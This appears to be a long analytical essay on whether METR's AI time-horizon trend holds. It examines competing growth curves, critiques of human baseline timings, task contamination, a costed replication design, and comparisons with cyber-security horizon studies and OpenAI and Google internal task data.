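The two-part curve is harder to rule out. After June 2026 its base and reasoning terms can each at most double, so the curve must stay below four times its June value. If it was still close to METR's seven-month trend then, its June value was about 4.5 hours, counting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon in February 2025. That puts the ceiling at 18 hours, or 28 if the newer tasks inflate horizons by 55%. A measurement of 27 hours makes the curve doubtful but doesn't quite exclude it. METR's seven-month exponential did no better, since from the same starting point it gives about three hours for February 2026, when METR measured twelve.

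None of this rules out the broader idea that progress follows some S-curve, because each time a model exceeds the ceiling, a new fit will produce a higher ceiling and a later inflection. METR rejects logistic fits because, on data from only the left side of the curve, small differences can yield "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings. Ge and colleagues' explanation also lets a defender of the S-curve attribute continued growth to a new breakthrough. A fair test therefore requires the defender to name a ceiling and a date beforehand, and to say what would count as a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning.

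### What the existing data cannot decide

Moss reanalysed METR's past data with a careful Bayesian method and still found that four curves fit it about equally well. The method borrows a model from educational testing in which each AI has an ability and each task has a difficulty. A task's difficulty depends on how long it takes people, plus a random part. Ability follows one of the four curves over time: a straight line (which means exponential growth in the time horizon), a quadratic, a power law, or an S-curve with a ceiling.

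Moss scored the four curves on how well they predict results left out of the fit. Their scores, summed over all the results, differed by at most about 6 points, and by about 3 once Moss added the older models. The power law could have bent either way, and the data favoured an upward bend. But the data don't rule out a slowdown, because the curve with a ceiling scored about as well as the rest. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a definite date. The estimate of that date barely moved from where Moss's starting assumptions had put it, so the data contained no information about it.

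The curves' forecasts differ far more than their scores. The horizon reaches 125 years between June 2031 and October 2033 under the exponential, and between July 2028 and March 2032 under the quadratic. The curve with a ceiling almost never reaches even one month. As Moss says, these ranges are too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as exactly known.

Moss's curve with a ceiling applies an S-shape to ability, which rises in step with the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues' logistic applies it to the horizon itself. A horizon of 27 hours can refute a ceiling of a few hours, but it has little bearing on a curve that levels off somewhere below a month. Two predictions of "a plateau" may therefore need different tests.

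### The dispute over faster-than-exponential growth

Some forecasters expect growth to be faster than exponential. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, which included such a curve for the time horizon. When GPT-5 came out that August, a commenter on tdo's post called it strong evidence against the curve. The model's horizon at 80% reliability was 25 minutes, while the scenario's curve reached four hours by the end of the year. The project's forecasters replied with graphs of simulated trajectories, and reported that fixing a bug improved the match with earlier models but made the prediction for GPT-5 slightly worse.

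The commenter was right about 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model at the end of the year, had an 80% horizon of 42 minutes, less than a fifth of the predicted value. ryan_greenblatt (2025), a more moderate observer, came to a similar view at the time in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. Greenblatt had thought a 50% horizon of eight hours by August was a real possibility. Instead, growth sped up only modestly, as the doubling time fell from about 185 days in 2024 to about 135 in 2025.

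A year later the same forecasters were wrong in the other direction. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI, and infers that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecaster in the group had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. All of them now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development.

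If the two camps had agreed to judge "faster-than-exponential growth" at the end of 2025, the critics would have won. The defenders have a much better case on the November 2026 evidence, but that is a different kind of evidence, about the overall pace of progress at one company. The time horizon shows less sign of an upward bend. Cotra puts its doubling time for 2025 alone at about 3.5 months, and Kinniment and colleagues found about 3.6 months in November 2026, which looks like fast but steady exponential growth. The tasks changed between the two estimates, however, and this could hide a modest acceleration.

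People also expect the upward bend for different reasons, which call for different measurements. If AI is speeding up AI research, other measures of ability should accelerate at about the same time. If the trend bends for the reason Kwa gave, that full human ability means an infinite horizon, the bend could appear in the horizon alone. Cotra describes another possibility, from Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR. A team can split up a month-long project but can hardly split up an hour of debugging, so Cunningham suggests that the calendar time a large team needs may be a better guide to difficulty than the hours one person needs. If so, horizons measured in solo hours should start to grow faster than exponentially at around the lengths that models reached in 2026, even if the underlying progress is steady. To test this, a replicator would have to time teams as well as individuals.

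### How long a test must run

Two exponentials with different doubling times drift apart at a constant rate on a logarithmic scale. If the doubling times are *τ*₁ and *τ*₂ months, with *τ*₁ the shorter, the number of months until they are *n* doublings apart is

$$\text{months} = n \cdot \frac{\tau_1 \tau_2}{\tau_2 - \tau_1}$$

Growth curves with doubling times of 4 and 7 months diverge by one doubling every (4 × 7)/(7 − 4), or 9.3, months. Curves with more similar doubling times take longer to diverge. METR's two estimates for models since 2023, 131 and 165 days, need about 21 months to differ by one doubling.

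The less precise the measurement, the further apart two growth curves must be before a test can distinguish them. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of 12.5 or about 3.6 doublings, so it extends on average 1.8 doublings to either side of the estimate. If growth follows one of the two curves and the measurement lands on it, the other curve falls outside an interval this wide once the curves are more than 1.8 doublings apart, which takes about 17 months.

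That average hides a difference between the two sides. The estimate of 12 hours lies 1.2 doublings above the bottom of the interval and 2.5 doublings below the top. A measurement like this can therefore exclude the slow curve after about 11 months if growth is in fact fast, but needs about 23 months to exclude the fast curve if growth is slow.

Because measurements scatter around the true value, the interval has only about an even chance of excluding the wrong curve at 17 months. An 80% chance would take about 24 months.

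Cotra's forecast for 2026 shows the difficulty. Starting from a horizon of about 5 hours in January, a doubling time of 212 days gives 16 hours by the end of the year, 118 days gives 43 hours, and the 2025 pace of 3.5 months gives 54 hours. The highest and lowest forecasts differ by 1.7 doublings, slightly less than half the width of the Opus 4.6 interval. In November, METR measured 27 hours on different tasks, which falls between the two lower forecasts and does not clearly favour either.

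A plateau is hard to predict, but it can be confirmed quickly. With a doubling time of four months, a logistic curve would fall outside the same interval about five months after its inflection point. Gradual acceleration, with each doubling 10% shorter than the last, would take about 21 months to separate from an exponential with a constant four-month doubling time.

Waiting helps to tell rival growth curves apart only if the intervals stop widening. On an ordinary benchmark, uncertainty shrinks as a model's score approaches 100%. A time horizon has no upper limit, so its interval widens when a model can do most of the longest tasks. Cotra thinks this is right, since nobody then knows how much more the model could do. The suite had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. In six attempts, Opus 4.6 solved four of them every time, another ten at least once, and the other five never.

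METR's horizon estimates also depend on the curve it fits to success rates. METR tried several alternatives to its logistic curve, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. In one experiment, it changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes. This made the fitted curve steeper, which reduced the horizon from 12 hours to 9 even though the model's record had improved. Reasonable choices generally gave horizons inside the published interval. But a difference of a quarter is about 0.4 doublings, which is how far the two exponentials diverge in four months, so both sides need to agree on the method before they start.

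### Why more models help less than expected

METR tests every model on the same tasks, so its largest source of error, the choice of tasks, pushes the horizons of all the newest models in the same direction. Measuring several models therefore shortens the wait less than it would if their errors were independent. With independent errors, four models would halve the uncertainty and cut the wait from 17 months to eight and a half.

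Let *ρ* be the correlation between the errors of any two models. Then *n* models are worth only as much as

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If *ρ* were 0.8, ten models would count as about 1.2, and even an unlimited number would shorten the wait only from 17 months to about 15. Nobody has published the real value of *ρ*, but METR's account of where its uncertainty comes from suggests that it is high.

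Comparing growth instead of levels cancels some of the shared error, which is why Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single horizon. The cancellation is only partial because short tasks largely determine the horizons of weak models, and long tasks those of strong ones. For example, leaving out the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40% but changed most other models' horizons by only 5 to 10%. Models spread over several years therefore give a better estimate of the doubling time than the same number released within a few months, but errors in the longest tasks can still distort the slope.

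METR calculates its published intervals separately for each model, by repeatedly drawing a random sample of its task families, tasks and attempts and recalculating the horizon. Intervals calculated this way cannot show how much error cancels. A replicator should instead repeatedly draw one sample of tasks, recalculate every model's horizon on that sample, and refit the trend line. The spread of the resulting doubling times includes the errors the models share. Adding models to this calculation will narrow the spread for a while, but once it stops narrowing, only new tasks can reduce it further.

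## Repeating the measurement of task length

METR needs to know how long every new task takes a human, and Witkin's main objection is that METR measures those times badly. Measurement error affects the doubling time only if it grows or shrinks with task length. Much of the evidence shows only that the times are too long, which METR already admits.

### Witkin's evidence

HCAST, METR's main collection of software tasks, supplied 97 of the 170 tasks in the March 2025 paper. Witkin counts 286 successful baselines for those 97, or about three per task. METR recruited its baseliners mainly through its employees' professional network, and Witkin argues that three people from one social circle cannot represent software engineers in general, let alone "humans".

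The small number of people timed is a lesser problem than any bias in whom METR recruits or how it pays them, because timing more people would not remove such a bias. In its March review of its modelling choices, METR found that 80% of individual baselines fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Averaging three baselines per task narrows this to a factor of about 1.8, and random errors of that size largely cancel over a hundred tasks.

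METR paid $50 to $100 an hour, so slower work earned more. Anyone who succeeded also got a bonus of half the hourly rate times the average time baseliners spent on the task, and the fastest person got a bonus of the full hourly rate times that average. Witkin thinks most baseliners still gained by working slowly, and the arithmetic supports this for a single task. Someone who takes 25% less time than average gives up a quarter of the average hourly pay, so hurrying pays off only if it raises their chance of being fastest by more than 25 percentage points. With three people whose times vary as much as METR found, it raises that chance by only about ten points. But a baseliner who has another paid task waiting loses no pay by finishing early.

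Witkin's most striking figure comes from a side experiment in which METR gave baseliners some issues from its own codebase. The METR engineers who maintain that code were 5 to 18 times faster. Witkin takes this as a measure of how much relevant expertise speeds up the work, but the maintainers also knew the code already. A specialist seeing it for the first time might have a much smaller advantage over the baseliners.

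METR acknowledges on its results page that its times probably overestimate how long an expert needs. It advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, not for someone who knows the project. The two sides therefore largely agree on the direction of the error but disagree about whether it matters for the trend.

### When the errors cancel

If experts needed a tenth of the measured time for every task, every time horizon would be a tenth as long. The doubling time would stay the same, as the defenders say, but models would reach any given task length 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10) later than METR's trend line implies. That delay is 23 months if each doubling takes seven months, and 12 months at the 3.6-month pace that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026.

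Witkin's answer amounts to saying that experts' times grow as a power of baseliners' times, with an exponent *γ* below 1. On logarithmic scales, *γ* is the slope of experts' times against baseliners' times. If *γ* is 0.8, a doubling time of seven months becomes 8.75 months.

The maintainers' speed doesn't determine *γ*, because a range of 5 to 18 times faster is consistent with almost any value. If the maintainers were 5 times faster on the shortest issues and 18 times faster on issues ten times as long, *γ* would be 0.44 and the doubling time would be 16 months instead of seven. If they were 18 times faster on the shortest issues and 5 times faster on the longer ones, *γ* would be 1.56 and the doubling time would be four and a half months.

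Another piece of Witkin's evidence points towards faster growth. METR watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Witkin correctly cites this as evidence that the baselines are inflated, but a fixed delay inflates short baselines by a larger proportion than long ones. If such delays make up half of a ten-minute baseline and a quarter of an eight-hour one, removing them gives a *γ* of about 1.1 and shortens the doubling time from 7 months to 6.3.

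The defenders' reply is much weaker for the recent trend than for the long one. The horizon doubled about 14.4 times in the seven years between GPT-2 (two seconds, 2019) and Claude Opus 4.6 (12 hours, February 2026), or once every 5.8 months. Halving the length of the longest tasks, so that 12 hours becomes 6, removes one doubling and raises the doubling time to 6.3 months. But the horizon was one hour only a year before Claude Opus 4.6, and over that year the same correction reduces the number of doublings from 3.6 to 2.6 and raises the doubling time from 3.3 months to 4.6.

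This correction is plausible because METR estimated, rather than measured, the times for most of its longest tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, gives these estimates as one reason not to take the 12-hour figure literally. Forecasters who extrapolate the fast recent trend therefore rely on the part of the scale that METR has measured least well.

### What METR's own data can show

METR calculates its confidence intervals after fixing the human times, so the intervals leave out any uncertainty about those times. Witkin correctly criticizes this, and also argues that nobody could calculate proper intervals for the baselines, because the sample is biased and the same people timed several tasks. But ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty from few attempts, failed attempts and estimated times through to the results, and the intervals for the horizons widened by only 14%. This answers Witkin's complaint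 about noise but not the one about bias, because no such calculation can remove a bias in recruitment.

ErnestScribbler also counted failed human attempts, which METR ignores when it sets a task's length. Suppose two people finish a task in two and four hours and a third gives up after six. METR would take the geometric mean of the two successes, 2.8 hours. But the third person would have needed more than six hours, so the geometric mean for all three is above 3.6 hours. Counting failures in a similar way raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47% but, like ErnestScribbler's other variations, changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

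METR left failures out because, as Kwa says in its note on limitations, baseliners often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* includes them by comparing models with the success rates that people achieved at each task length, and estimates that models will reach human-level horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027. It reports that METR plays down these success rates because the pay gave people too little reason to finish long tasks. If so, the times from successful attempts at long tasks are also suspect, because they come from people who were quick or persistent enough to finish.

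ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible bias. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest baseliners, the recorded times for those tasks are shorter than an average baseliner would need. Correcting for this would push *γ* above 1 and make the trend steeper, the opposite of what Witkin expects. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this. Moss had a similar problem, because METR's public files contain only an average time for each task, not individual times. METR could help both of them by publishing each attempt with an anonymous code for the person who made it. The evidence would still be weak, since the average baseliner attempted only about four tasks.

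METR's March review found an error that does favour Witkin. Among the tasks with the longest recorded times, some will have times that are too long by chance. METR's estimated times are especially prone to this, because only 80% of them fall within a factor of four of the true length. To gauge the effect, METR added random error to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. This lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR could not rule out a reduction of zero or of 60%. The horizons of models before Opus 4.5 hardly changed.

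An error that affects only the newest models makes the line too steep. A line through two models, the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, has a doubling time of about 4.5 months, and METR's correction would raise it to about 4.9. The change would be smaller in a line fitted to all the models, which is consistent with ErnestScribbler's limit of 10%.

The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes is a different weakness, because human time is a poor guide to difficulty there. When they allowed for this, their estimates predicted held-out results better on all twelve measures, and the horizon estimates for some models in the 2 to 15 minute range fell outside METR's published intervals. Their method cannot show whether AI systems find these tasks equally hard or whether the human times are inaccurate. Reading the instructions takes up a large and variable share of such short baselines,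 which could put tasks in the wrong order when the work itself differs little. New timings that record reading separately would help decide between these explanations.

Even so, METR's times do track difficulty over the whole range. *How to game the METR plot* suggested that this might be true only for tasks of under a minute. A commenter removed those tasks and found nearly the same slope between task length and the models' success, though human time then explained 51% of the variation in success instead of 83%.

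The known errors do not all push the same way:

| Possible error | Effect on METR's times | *γ* | Corrected doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts save proportionally more on long tasks | Long tasks look too long | Below 1 | Longer |
| Random error in the longest times | Longest tasks look too long | Below 1 | Longer |
| Time spent reading instructions | Short tasks look too long | Above 1 | Shorter |
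| METR ignores failed attempts | Long tasks look too short, if people fail them more often | Above 1 | Shorter |
| Stronger baseliners got harder tasks | Long tasks look too short | Above 1 | Shorter |

The reanalyses limit the second and fourth of these fairly well for the long trend. They provide little information about experts because METR's data include too few of them.

### Public tasks and memorised solutions

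Contamination could also distort the slope, even if every human time were accurate. A model can memorise only what was online before its training ended, so leaked solutions would tend to help later models more and make the doubling time look too short.

Witkin reports that about a third of HCAST's tasks have public solutions. The March 2025 paper used 46 families of related HCAST tasks, of which Witkin identified 35. Eleven of those had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. METR's count for the later 1.1 suite is much lower, with 34 of the 228 tasks having both a public description and a public solution. Part of the gap comes from Witkin's inclusion of tasks with no public solution, which would be much harder for a model to memorise.

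Removing every doubtful task from the original suite leaves too few for a precise estimate. Only 32 of the 170 tasks were longer ones that METR had kept fully private. Combined with the very short tasks, they gave a doubling time of roughly eight months instead of seven, with very wide error bars. Without the short tasks, the trend for 2024 and 2025 reached a one-month horizon anywhere from early 2026 to mid-2047.

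Keeping the tasks private also doesn't stop a company from training its models on similar ones, perhaps without even thinking of METR. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the paper that introduced HCAST describes the topic of every task. Many of the tasks that take one to four hours are cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning exercises. Models trained on similar problems would gain real skill, but the suite would exaggerate how far that skill extends to other kinds of tasks.

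A replicator can separate these explanations by writing a private twin for each public task, matched for topic and human time. If a model passes the public tasks more often than their twins, and earlier models do not, it has probably memorised some of the public tasks. If it does equally well on the twins but worse on private tasks about topics that METR never published, its developer has probably trained it on the kinds of problem in the public tasks. Neither comparison works if the twins leak, so the replicator must run them only through services that keep no record of the text, as METR does with its private tasks.

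### A replication that would decide between them

A replicator can answer the question about human times without new AI results. METR publishes every model's passes and failures, so the replicator can time new people on the old tasks, substitute their times for METR's and refit the trend. This doesn't require rerunning GPT-3, which OpenAI has withdrawn, but METR would have to share its private tasks.

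Witkin wants a larger, random sample of engineers, which requires a list to draw from. The list might contain everyone who contributed code to certain widely used open-source projects in the past year, or all the engineers at a few large companies. The replicator would invite people from it at random and report how many refused. The sample would include two groups, engineers who meet METR's hiring criteria for general experience and specialists who had done the same kind of task for pay within the past year. Nobody in either group would have seen the task's code before. To measure how much familiarity with the code helps, the replicator could give a random half of the specialists a few paid hours with it before timing them on the task.

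METR's records cannot show who got which task and why, so a computer should assign tasks at random within each specialty and also assign the pay scheme for each task. Each person would do some tasks under METR's hourly scheme with its bonuses, and others for a fixed fee on success. A fixed fee rewards speed but tempts people to abandon tasks that turn out to be long, and ignoring those attempts would bias the result. Every abandoned attempt should therefore count as evidence that the task takes that person longer than the time they had spent. The only exceptions would be failures caused by faulty software, and whoever decides which failures qualify should not know the person's group or pay scheme.

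The obvious way to find *γ*, plotting the specialists' times against METR's and fitting a line, would wrongly favor Witkin because random error in METR's times flattens the line. On tasks spread evenly (on a logarithmic scale) from one minute to 16 hours, with METR's usual error in its estimated times, the fitted slope would be about 0.78 even if the true *γ* were exactly 1. With three baselines for every task, it would be about 0.95.

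The replicator can avoid this by using METR's old times only to sort the tasks into a short band and a long band, and then comparing the two new groups:

$$\gamma = \frac{\ln s_{\text{long}} - \ln s_{\text{short}}}{\ln g_{\text{long}} - \ln g_{\text{short}}}$$

Here *s* is the specialists' average time in each band and *g* is the general engineers' average time. Errors in METR's old times may put a task in the wrong band, but this affects both new groups equally. For example, *γ* is 0.70 if the general engineers average 10 minutes in the short band and 8 hours in the long one, while the specialists average 8 minutes and 2 hours. Separately comparing the general engineers' times with METR's original baselines would show how much pay and random error had distorted the old times.

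Witkin should predict a *γ* of about 0.7, which is close to what Witkin's five-hour example implies. The doubling time for the models in the March 2025 paper would then be ten months. METR and Lewis, who agree on this point, should both predict about 1. A result below 0.8, or a doubling time above 8.75 months, would support Witkin. A result above 0.9, or a doubling time below 7.8 months, would support METR and Lewis, and anything in between would support neither side. Setting Witkin's threshold at ten months would be unfair, because if *γ* were 0.7, an accurate study would come out below ten months about half the time.

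Both sides should make a separate forecast for tasks longer than an hour, because the fast recent trend depends on those tasks. A defender of the trend could be wrong about them even if their forecast for the full range of tasks is accurate.

### What it would cost

The study would be surprisingly cheap for the full range. Suppose it uses 60 tasks spread evenly from one minute to 16 hours, each timed by three specialists and three general engineers. If individual times vary as much as METR found, and the specialists' advantage typically varies by a factor of 1.6 from task to task, the standard error of *γ* is a little over 0.05. The estimate would then fall below 0.8 more than nine times out of ten if the true value is 0.7, and above 0.9 equally reliably if the true value is 1. The average task would take about 2.3 hours, so the study would need at most 840 hours of work if the specialists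 are no slower than the others. At $100 an hour, that would cost up to $84,000, excluding failed attempts. METR spent more than $150,000 on its original baselines.

The recent trend is far more expensive to check. Tasks between one and 16 hours cover a much narrower range, so the same error in each task's time changes the slope more, and the replicator needs about six times as many tasks for the same precision. These tasks also take longer. The study would need around 370 of them and 12,000 hours of work, at a cost of about $1.2 million. METR's 1.1 suite has only 228 tasks of all lengths, so someone would have to write most of the long ones first. Running the models more often on the existing tasks would add little information, because Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent.

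Measuring high reliability would cost even more. Kwa estimates that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. The number makes sense, because a model that fails 1% of tasks has a 5% chance of passing 300 in a row. If each band covers one doubling of task length, there are about ten bands between one minute and 16 hours, so the suite would need about 3,000 tasks. Timing three people on each would take about 21,000 hours and cost about $2.1 million, not counting the work of writing the tasks. The share of broken or unfair tasks would also have to be well under 1%. If it were 2%, even a perfect model would score 98%, and METR's method would put its 99% horizon at zero.

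## Testing whether the trend holds on other tasks and in real work

More accurate human times would improve METR's trend for METR's own tasks, but most forecasts concern other work. A conceptual replication on different tasks is more convincing if different people also choose the tasks, time the humans and judge the results. Such a study can test predictions about both the time horizon on a given date and how fast it grows. If horizons in some line of work are 1/32 as long as METR's but double equally fast, that work lags by five doublings, or 18 months at the pace METR measured in November 2026. If they also double more slowly, the lag keeps growing.

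### METR's comparison across domains

METR tried this itself in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), which reuses published scores on nine existing benchmarks. METR chose benchmarks for which it could estimate how long the tasks take people and find results for many leading models. It also included Tesla's driver-assistance software, counting an hour without the driver taking over as success at an hour-long task.

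On mathematics, science and programming benchmarks, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. On METR's own suite, the horizon was about 100 minutes and doubled about every four months, in the middle of both ranges. Horizons for operating a computer by mouse or browser were far shorter but grew about as fast. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential.

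The human times behind these results are much weaker than those for METR's own suite:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Source of the human times |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing open-source software | Estimates collected by OpenAI |
| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | Kwa's rule of thumb: 8, 20 or 40 minutes by difficulty |
| MATH | Contest mathematics | Kwa's own times on 28 questions |
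| Mock AIME | Harder contest mathematics | Kwa's estimate from the exam's three-hour limit |
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | Average of two experts' time annotations |
| OSWorld | Using a desktop computer | Length of demonstrations, adjusted for human failures |
| WebArena | Using websites | Recordings of people doing the tasks |
| RLBench | Controlling a robot arm | Length of demonstrations |
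| Video-MME | Questions about videos | Length of the video |

Kwa guessed the task times for three of the nine benchmarks, and these guesses affect the growth rate as well as the level. On LiveCodeBench, models' success fell much more steeply with task length than on METR's suite. METR calculated that the two slopes would match only if hard problems took 40 times as long as easy ones, rather than the five times Kwa had assumed. METR thinks a ratio of 40 is unlikely, but it would divide the benchmark's doubling time by about 2.3 (ln 40 / ln 5).

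Some benchmarks publish only an overall score, so METR had to assume how steeply success falls with task length. It used the average from its own suite, where each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. Suppose a model scores 90% on tasks that all take people 20 minutes. On METR's assumption, its horizon is a little over four hours. If each doubling of task length instead multiplies the odds of failure by 3.3, the curve is twice as steep and the horizon is only 71 minutes. The horizon's true doubling time would then be twice as long as METR's estimate. METR tested this shortcut on its own suite and usually came within 25% of the full method, but the test was easy because the assumed slope came from that suite. On LiveCodeBench, the shortcut made growth look too fast.

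Task length doesn't always predict difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes, a small drop for such a large difference in length. METR left video out of its main analysis because a horizon would mean little there. It excluded any benchmark if, for more than half of the models, doubling the length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. This rule is sensible, but it limits the finding of exponential growth to domains where longer tasks are clearly harder. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing plots of difficulty against human time alongside the horizons from any new suite, so that readers can check whether its longer tasks are harder.

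### What would count as independent evidence

Witkin objected in Transformer that these benchmarks share METR's faults. Guessed task times are the least worrying of those faults when estimating the growth rate. Different people's guesses should err in different directions, so using nine benchmarks would partly average out the errors, though less so when one person guessed for three of them. Companies' training for the benchmarks is more serious, because it could speed up progress on all of them together. If the errors in the benchmarks' growth rates had a correlation of 0.5, nine benchmarks would give only as much information as about 1.8 independent ones, by the formula that applies to models tested on the same tasks.

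METR concedes much of this. It expects every benchmark to be easier than real work in the same field, because companies can train on tasks that are cheap to run and score. It also suspects that researchers tend to publish benchmarks in fields where progress is about to happen. METR did not know whether AI performance on real work differs from performance on benchmarks only by a constant factor or also in how fast it grows. A replication should mainly try to find this out.

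Some evidence suggests that the pace of progress depends on what companies focus on in training. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by the research group Epoch AI, found faster recent growth on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on a fourth, WeirdML, which tests models without external tools, a setting that companies have not focused on in training. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too few to rule out a change of pace.

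The Tesla figure is also suggestive, because it is the only one in METR's comparison that comes from ordinary use and it grew the slowest. But it is one case, in a field with little connection to language models, and drivers may switch the software on only where they expect it to work well. METR also thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla.

To answer Witkin, a replication needs tasks that AI companies have had no chance or reason to train on, completion times measured on people METR did not recruit, and a way to judge success other than an automatic check. Each of these conditions removes only one of the shared errors.

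### Time-horizon studies in cyber security

Other groups have applied METR's method to offensive cyber security (finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems). *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) used four existing sets of tasks and a fifth built for the study. It found a doubling time of about five months and a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best models of mid-2025. A later post, *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025), listed the study's weaknesses, including that each model had only one attempt at each task and that the human times were estimates.

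The AI safety firm Lyptus Research ran a larger study, working with ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452* adds that the study covered seven benchmarks and a new set of 291 tasks, with time estimates that the experts helped calibrate. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own suite, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the 80% horizon's doubling time since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared.

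| Study | Doubling time | Horizon of the best models |
|---|---|---|
| Peters, mid-2025 | 5 months | 6 minutes (50%) |
| Lyptus, models since 2019 | 9.8 months | 3.2 hours (50%) |
| Lyptus, models since 2024 | 5.7 months | 3.2 hours (50%) |
| AISI, estimate of November 2025 | 8 months | |
| AISI, estimate of February 2026 | 4.7 months | |
| METR 1.1 suite, models since 2019 | 6.4 months | 12 hours (50%) |
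| METR 1.1 suite, models since 2024 | 2.9 months | 12 hours (50%) |

All of these studies found rapid exponential growth, which supports the broad claim, but their estimates agree less well. METR's horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is nearly four times as long as Lyptus's. Lyptus's doubling times are also 1.5 to 2 times as long as METR's for the same starting years.

Horizons from different studies are even harder to combine. Peters's six-minute horizon and Lyptus's 3.2-hour horizon are five doublings apart, but the models are only about eight months apart. That would be a doubling about every seven weeks, far faster than either study found. Most of the difference must come from the tasks, the human times or the elicitation.

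Elicitation alone can change the result a great deal. Lyptus capped each attempt at two million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. agentlab-fun's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that when Lyptus gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens for the tasks it had failed, the model's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At the growth rate Lyptus estimated, a rise that large would take ten months. Part of it may come from retesting only the tasks the model had failed. Even so, a fixed cap probably makes growth look slower than it is, because newer models can keep working usefully for longer and are therefore held back more than older ones.

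The National CIO Review's *AI Just Surpassed Every Cybersecurity Benchmark Experts Were Tracking* reports that without caps, models succeed so often on AISI's tasks, the longest of which take 12 hours, that AISI cannot calculate a meaningful horizon. AISI's estimate of the doubling time also fell by about 40% in three months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the new trend. An estimate that changes this quickly can't refute METR's or strongly confirm it.

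People outside METR ran these studies, mostly on tasks METR had not used. Their subject overlaps more with METR's, since METR's suite already includes cyber security, and a computer can usually check whether a break-in succeeded. The studies therefore make it unlikely that the trend is peculiar to METR, but they do not test Witkin's objection about training or Scholl's about checkable tasks.

### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

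In November 2026, the writer Ramez Naam compared METR's trend with data on how AI companies use their own models in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam estimated METR-style horizons from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. At 80% success, these were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal work for matched models, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the most advanced model on 1 September, Naam estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

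If this is right, AI performance on real work differs from benchmark performance in both level and growth, which is the worst case for anyone extrapolating METR's trend. The tasks are much closer to what forecasters care about than those in any benchmark.

The OpenAI data come from *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's November report on how coding agents are speeding up its research and where they remain uneven. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents finished 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Employees chose which tasks to delegate, so the tasks are neither a random sample of OpenAI's work nor a fixed suite. Researchers probably keep back some work that they expect an agent to get wrong, which makes the agents look better. They may also delegate harder work as the agents improve, which would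 make growth look slower.

There are signs that they do. An earlier report in the series, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), says that agents were taking on increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often. It also announces that OpenAI has reached its goal of building an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 12-minute horizon at 80% success, because OpenAI's definition of an intern does not include a success rate.

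Using 80% makes the gap look larger. A logistic curve through OpenAI's two figures, 80% at 12 minutes and 46% at about three hours, gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. Kinniment and colleagues reported 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, about 13 times as long. This ratio is rough because the figures may cover different models, but it is far below 133.

The first of three objections in Naam's essay is that ECI might not be the right measure, and this does weaken the ratio of 133. Naam's estimate of 26.7 hours at 80% success for September is almost the same as METR's longest 50% horizon for a public model in November. METR's 80% horizons for leading models have usually been four to seven times shorter than their 50% horizons. Starting from METR's 27-hour figure at 50% success would therefore lower the ratio to between 20 and 35, close to Naam's figure for matched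 models.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Such a lead could help explain the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare those two companies with the most advanced model anywhere, but it can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because Naam matched the models. Naam also complains that Anthropic has not published comparable data, so outsiders cannot check how far its lead extends to internal work.

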